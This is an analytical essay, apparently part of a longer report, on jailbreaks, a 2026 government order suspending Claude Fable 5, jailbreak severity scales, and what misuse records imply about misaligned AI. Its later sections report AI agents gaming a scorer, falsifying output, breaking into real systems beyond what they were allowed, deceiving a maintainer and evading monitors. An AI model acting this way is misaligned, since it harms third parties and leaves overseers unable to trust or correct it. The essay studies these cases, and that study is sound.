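It is unclear how far to trust any of these forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Most of the biosecurity experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

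This is a reason to give more weight to forecasts that assume rapid progress, but not necessarily to raise every forecast of harm. Before the Active Site laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help novices much more than it did.

### Harms nobody has listed

All these calculations start from an event that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who uses only the first group estimates the frequency of catastrophe as the number of events divided by the years observed. With no events, the estimate is zero, and so is its uncertainty under the standard formula. The analyst would then be certain that the frequency is zero, which four years without a catastrophe can't establish.

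Including imagined events makes the estimate less naive, but it can still be too low if the analyst misses some scenarios. Suppose one scenario would happen once every 50 years on average and kill a million people each time, and an analyst who doesn't look for scenarios systematically has a 25% chance of thinking of it. On average, that analyst would count only 5,000 of its 20,000 expected deaths a year.

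Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. For a government exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The two scenarios in the Belfer Center paper on AI-enabled terrorism could be a starting point for a similar exercise.

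Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should also prevent some false alarms, because an underwriter can judge a frightening story extremely unlikely. But the underwriters would have no actual disaster to check their estimates against. A vivid story might also sway them, or they might give too much weight to disasters that resemble familiar ones.

Even a perfect version of this process would assign no probability to harms nobody has imagined. A broad question, such as the one about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people, lets forecasters add some probability for surprises, but their median of 62% doesn't show how much they added or whether it was enough.

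## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Officials sometimes have to decide how to respond to a jailbreak before they have any record from which to estimate its harm. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models because of a jailbreak, although nobody had reported any harm from it. Anthropic then took the models offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### From release to recall

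Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic rates Mythos above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

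Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, three days after Fable's public release.

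The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Just Security considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about shipments of computer chips to China. Just Security calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented and says the models had faced no export restrictions before.

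The officials' reasons are known only from the press and Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, which are meant to keep users from the hacking abilities of Mythos. Neither article includes an estimate of the damage officials expected. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos, whose users had already been vetted and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

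The government let Anthropic restore Mythos first, on June 26, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

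Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments in addition to the classifier, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks.

### How strong Anthropic's reply was

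Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, argued that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By the end of the month, Anthropic had reported that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 had all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

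If that is right, the suspension did not deprive attackers of anything described in Amazon's report, because they could have used one of the other models. The claim is specific enough for others to check. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had a lot to lose because it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month.

The reply also leaves open what the jailbreak could do on other code. Amazon's technique found easy flaws in one codebase, but on different code it might have exposed hard ones that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report.

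The exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. The code may have been harmless, since Haiku could write it, but Fable's classifiers seem to have let through something they were meant to block. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things the classifiers should stop, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work.

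There is little independent evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, not how much Amazon's technique would have helped an attacker.

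Outside testers can't settle the matter either. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable in July, but by then the new classifier was in place. Schneier didn't say how much the early bypass had unlocked. A model with excellent safeguards and no known universal jailbreak can still have a few narrow ones.

### Whether Anthropic was a special target

Some observers suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

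The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That was a request rather than an order, but officials may have started with a request to Anthropic as well. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's harsher treatment might therefore reflect this refusal more than the old quarrel. Neither the refusal nor the quarrel explains why GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls if it could find the same flaws.

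The best defence of the order came from Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who pointed out that Anthropic had been describing its own product as a munition. It had called the first version of Mythos too dangerous to release broadly, then presented Fable as the same kind of model made safe by its safeguards. The worst-case argument requires that a flaw exists and that exploiting it would do great harm. Amazon's researchers had just shown the first, and Anthropic had been telling people the second for months. An official who knew only this on a Friday afternoon could reasonably have been alarmed.

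### A bypass, uplift or harm

As far as outsiders can tell, officials acted because a bypass existed in a very capable model. This standard is useful because a tester either gets past a safeguard or doesn't, which leaves the developer little room to argue. But every model fails it. Anthropic said that all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers.

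That goes a little too far, because a government could apply the standard only to models with dangerous abilities that no other public model has. The standard would still cover many new flagship models, since developers release them largely because they can do more than the last ones. The prospect of a halt counts against the standard only for people who want releases to continue. Ball speculated that people who fear AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps including some of Anthropic's staff, might welcome the order for that reason.

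Anthropic's own standard was uplift, which is the better test of whether withdrawing one model will do any good. But a developer can much more easily skew the result in its own favor, because it usually knows the most about the model and has the strongest reason to find that the uplift is small. According to AI Frontiers, testers face the same problem when they report jailbreaks, because developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

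A rough check was quick in this case, since Anthropic had already established by the night of the order that other models could do what the report showed. Officials could have asked CAISI to repeat that comparison before they cut anyone off, or in the days after, and they would have learned that at least the demonstrated abilities were not new.

The eventual fix is hard to justify by the uplift standard. The new classifier blocks behaviour that Anthropic considers harmless, and it also blocks a larger number of innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, customers now get more refusals for almost no gain in safety. The classifier makes sense mainly as a response to officials who cared that a bypass existed.

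Neither side proposed waiting for harm before acting. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak "that led to a harmful result", but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent legal process. Waiting works tolerably well for ordinary crime, where a company can ban the first offenders and fix the flaw they used, but it is useless against a single attack that kills thousands of people.

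The lack of reported harm in June also can't show that the order was unnecessary. Attackers had three days with Fable before the suspension, and it came back with a different classifier. We would expect no reported harm in those three days under almost any view of how dangerous the original version was.

The three standards are most useful when applied in order. A confirmed bypass is a good reason to measure uplift immediately, and a large uplift is a good reason to withdraw a model without waiting for someone to be harmed. On the public evidence, the government went from the bypass to the withdrawal without measuring uplift. It may have had evidence it didn't publish, but outsiders can't count that in its favor.

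### Anthropic's severity scale

Once Fable was back, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such findings, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on July 3. Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass, is one of the partners helping to develop it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

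| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
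| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but never lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with others.

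If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public the jailbreak is. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would get a serious rating, while the same jailbreak today would get CJS-0. Anthropic explains that the model has done the same thing in each case and only the baseline has changed.

By this rule, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right about what the weaker models could do. Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of losing its flagship product because of that jailbreak. The gate is still sensible, but because so much depends on one score, someone other than the developer should assign it.

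Adding the scores also hides how they interact. If each axis is scored in whole points, a jailbreak with four points for capability gain and none elsewhere has the same total as one with a single point on every axis. The first might give an expert a devastating new attack that is hard to repeat, while the second might offer only a minor convenience. The risk of catastrophe depends on the product of these factors, so a sum can rank two jailbreaks in the wrong order.

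A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores nothing for discoverability, even if the specialists work for a hostile government. Such an attacker might save the jailbreak for a better model. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the level, but only if they found out who had the jailbreak.

Security teams have dealt with similar problems for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in three security systems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate how severe a software flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Anthropic's scale is closest to CVSS. It rates severity but doesn't set a level at which a government should pull a model from the market, which was the question in June.

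In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took up the idea and proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira names capability gain, scope and ease of deployment as the three criteria. These closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes, so uplift is on its way to becoming the industry's shared standard, though one written by the companies whose products it grades.

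### Small gains and a rising baseline

Scales like these are used to rate one jailbreak at a time, but many of the attackers in Anthropic's own reports split their work into pieces that each looked harmless. An attacker might combine ten narrow jailbreaks, each rated low, to complete an attack that none of them would allow alone. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level when jailbreaks link together, but assessors can only do this if they notice the link.

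Chains of this kind may be easy to miss. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades a related problem, in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent working for someone else. Its scale is based on the worst thing the agent did, and the top level is for sequences that get worse from step to step, such as sending private data to an outsider and then deleting the record. A panel of leading AI models mostly reproduced the right grades, but the models were all weaker at grading those sequences. Human experts grading jailbreaks might do better, but companies with thousands of reports to sort will be tempted to leave much of the grading to AI.

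The rising baseline is a deeper problem. Suppose each new model lets attackers do 10% more damage than the best model already available, and assessors treat 10% as no real gain. They would score every jailbreak zero, even though attackers could do 2.6 times as much damage after ten releases as at the start, and 6.7 times as much after twenty. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called how to set a baseline an open question and suggested that shared industry practices might help resolve it.

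A moving baseline also lets companies use each other's models as an excuse. If two developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model gives an attacker nothing new, because the attacker could have jailbroken the other one. The company that releases second can always make this argument.

A jailbreak's score can fall even while the danger rises. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind at hacking, so a jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated merely informational by the following January, because anyone could then download a model with the same abilities and no effective safeguards. Log4Shell makes a falling score look more reassuring than it would be in this case, because the tools that now detect Log4Shell are scanners, which show system owners what to fix. Another model that can write the same attack is of some use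 to defenders, but it doesn't patch anything by itself.

A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before language models existed, would measure the accumulated danger. The moving baseline suits a single company deciding about its own product better, because withdrawing one model achieves little while rivals offer the same abilities. A government can restrict every model at once, so it has reason to watch the fixed baseline as well. The June order fits neither baseline well. If the abilities in Amazon's report were too dangerous for the public, GPT-5.5 should have gone offline too. Otherwise, Fable could have stayed up while Anthropic fixed the flaw.

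## Whether the record on misuse says anything about misaligned AI

The officials who acted against Claude Fable 5 in June were worried about misuse. Harm from jailbreaks has stayed low partly because few people want a catastrophe, which is no guide to what a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' wishes, would do. The low harm is therefore less reassuring about misalignment than about misuse, even though both worst-case arguments start from a flaw and end in a disaster.

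### Who controls a jailbroken model

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think jailbreaks are no evidence that AI is hard to control, because they regard a jailbreak as one more way of controlling it. The developer trains the model to refuse, a user finds words that make it comply, and the model follows whoever influenced it last, so in their view some human is in control throughout. Their essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1%. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, discusses the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

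In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks objects that the developer wanted a model that would never say, for example, something racist, whatever anyone typed. If a little pressure can make the model say it, the developer has failed to align the model, even though the attacker has succeeded.

The two sides are answering different questions. Pope and Belrose are right that a jailbroken model is obedient. If early chatbots had pursued stubborn aims of their own, strangers would probably have found it harder to redirect them with a made-up story. But Marks is also right that the developer couldn't make one simple rule hold. A developer who wants a model to behave well without supervision needs its rules to hold in situations nobody tested, and jailbreaks are evidence that they may not.

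They may also have different systems in mind. Marks is very optimistic about models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans, and worries mainly about much smarter ones whose work people would struggle to check. Nobody has jailbroken a system like that, so the record can't settle this part of the disagreement.

### Whether models learned the rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws a more pessimistic conclusion. Inner misalignment means that a model behaves well in training because it has learned something that merely coincides with what the developer wanted, and then behaves differently when conditions change. The essay's argument goes like this:

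1. A model that has read much of the internet knows that instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful, and apparently still knows it while jailbroken.
2. Its training pointed the right way, because nobody rewarded such answers.
3. Developers had strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks, and they tried for years.
4. Cheap tricks, such as making the request in another language or in the past tense, kept working.
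5. So the models learned cues that usually accompany harmful requests, instead of a rule against helping people do serious harm.

The essay argues against the view that capable models will absorb human values almost by default because their training text is full of them. If that were true, a rule this simple and heavily reinforced should have been one of the easiest to learn.

One reply is that many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. A commenter gives the example of a user who asks for a napalm recipe that a late grandmother supposedly sang as a lullaby. A model that believes the story is gullible rather than cruel, and the trick works only because the model has some moral sense to appeal to. The recorded attacks partly support this reply. Many of the attackers Anthropic caught had posed as security testers, and much of what they asked for would have been legitimate if they had been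 telling the truth. The reply works less well for the attacker in Operation Snowball, who simply told the model to treat refusals as malfunctions.

Another commenter argues that a language model can play many characters, and that some jailbreaks switch it from the helpful assistant to someone without scruples. The assistant may be well aligned, but it is no longer the character answering. The essay's author largely accepts this description but replies that safety depends on the whole system. The good character has to stay in charge under pressure, and jailbreaks show that it often doesn't. That answer seems right for anyone deciding whether to trust a model.

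A third possibility is that jailbreaks are ordinary failures of robustness, since almost any learned system makes mistakes on inputs designed to confuse it. The essay answers that these models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. But a model can call a request harmful when asked directly and still fail to recognise the same request in disguise.

Jailbreaking has also become harder since the essay appeared, at least for the best-defended models. This is weaker evidence against the essay than it looks, because much of the improvement came from classifiers outside the model, which can block a dangerous answer even if the model hasn't learned not to give one.

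The essay therefore makes a reasonable case that training instilled the rule unreliably. The most frightening scenarios require models that pursue some other goal, and the essay doesn't show that these models did.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several models broke into real systems without any outsider jailbreaking them. Testers had asked them to hack, but only targets set up for the tests.

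The largest case involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each working in its own isolated environment on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In July they used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the case in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

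The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and computing resources that the group could share. Some agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the rest. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

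OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left the extent of the security breach out of their investigation, so their work doesn't measure the damage. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's models also compromised accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped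 when it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic revised that judgment, saying it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers reran the model with clearer evidence, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, but no goals beyond the task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to evade oversight.

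UK AISI's *Incident Report* also describes deception, in a July exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

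*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This resembles the case described in the essay on inner misalignment, where a model can state a rule but doesn't follow it, and here no user was trying to trick the model.

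### Who looks for the failure

Few people have both the skill to exploit a jailbreak and the wish to do great harm with it. A misaligned model doesn't depend on such a person. It finds weaknesses to exploit on its own, and it can cause harm as a means to another goal, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they were mostly trying to pass a test.

The misuse record is therefore not evidence about a misaligned model's motives, because its most reassuring lesson is about people. It does provide some evidence about the practical obstacles such a model would face. A model trying to make a virus would need materials and a laboratory, just as a terrorist would, and would also need someone to do the physical work. Those obstacles would not prevent a cyberattack, and all the break-ins of 2026 were cyberattacks.

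During AISI's exercise, an agent planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. It is therefore no longer quite true that a human always performs the jailbreak, a point that people who agreed with Pope and Belrose used to make.

### Whether copies fail together

A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model generally works on all of them, so the misuse record shows that copies share weaknesses. But the people who exploit those weaknesses have different aims and mostly act alone, so a thief's success, for example, doesn't make a spy more likely to attack. Copies of a misaligned model could share an aim as well as a weakness, and the misuse record contains nothing comparable.

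How much we can learn from a period without failures depends on whether copies of a model fail independently or together. Suppose 1,000 copies are at work, and each has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance of a week without any failure is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so one such week would practically rule out this level of risk. If instead there is a 1% chance each week of an event that makes all 1,000 fail at once, a week without failures has a 99% chance of happening and is almost no evidence against that risk. Millions of harmless conversations may therefore be weak evidence about a failure that all copies would share.

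The incidents fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's exercise, so identical copies with similar tasks often behaved differently. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four of its runs. The OpenAI agents could communicate, and within hours of one agent finding a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it. But about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack.

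### Whether the failure can stay hidden

Human attackers hide too, but they could hardly hide a catastrophe, so the lack of one is evidence about misuse. However, a model that behaved well until it had a good chance of success would leave the same record as a model with no bad intentions. A model that waits may lose its chance, much like a human who saves a jailbreak for later, because its developer may soon replace it. But its successor might have the same disposition if the developer trained it in a similar way.

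Pope and Belrose's best answer is that developers can study an AI in ways nobody can study a person. They can inspect its internals and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like. Anthropic studied Mythos 5 this way and found, for example, that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. Anthropic's investigation supports this, since its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

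The incidents also show that even undisguised failures can go unnoticed for months. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't detected the break-ins. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company didn't find it until August. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive.

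The OpenAI agents tried to disguise their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained deliberately falsified output, though all the cases they saw were easy-to-notice tests. The agents also tried to alter the official record of their actions, but the investigators saw no case in which they succeeded. The agents were usually trying to fool the scorer, but a model that can do that has some of the skills it would need to fool a person.

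### Whether anyone can correct it afterwards

The misuse record is most informative about whether developers can recover from failures. They have repeatedly found jailbreaks, blocked them and banned the people who used them, and no single failure has been beyond repair. Something similar happened with the break-ins. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

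The newer models may not be safer. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave in the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic also couldn't find a single root cause, which makes it harder to know whether it has fixed the problem or only its most visible form.

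The worst case for misalignment is a failure that leaves people unable to correct it, for example because the model has copied itself somewhere its developer can't reach. A long series of repairable failures is weak evidence about that kind of failure. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 warning from OpenAI that humans won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. If that is right, the methods that have worked on jailbreaks could fail on those systems, where people would need them most.

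### What each side can claim from the break-ins

Optimists can fairly say that the models stuck to their tasks, and that nobody has found an AI with plans of its own. Ordinary precautions would also have prevented much of the trouble. Anthropic thinks its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker. OpenAI told Scientific American that AISI's test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

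That defence has limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases in which Claude got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The impact was minimal, but some of these cases happened during the company's everyday use of Claude, not in hacking tests. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

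Pessimists can claim that AI systems have now acted against their developers' wishes, at scale and with real victims, while pursuing goals as ordinary as a test score. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the OpenAI incident "exactly what has been predicted". He is right about the general pattern, in which capable agents treat other people's security as an obstacle to an assigned goal. But pessimists have also predicted that AI systems will seek lasting power or turn on humanity, and the investigators found neither in this incident, where the agents cooperated to cheat.

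Anthropic has moved slightly towards the pessimists' view. The *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

The modest damage is weak evidence for either side. The earliest of these break-ins dates from January 2026, so there has been less than a year in which to observe a catastrophe, even if every month since then counts as full exposure. Luck and alert strangers also limited the damage. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
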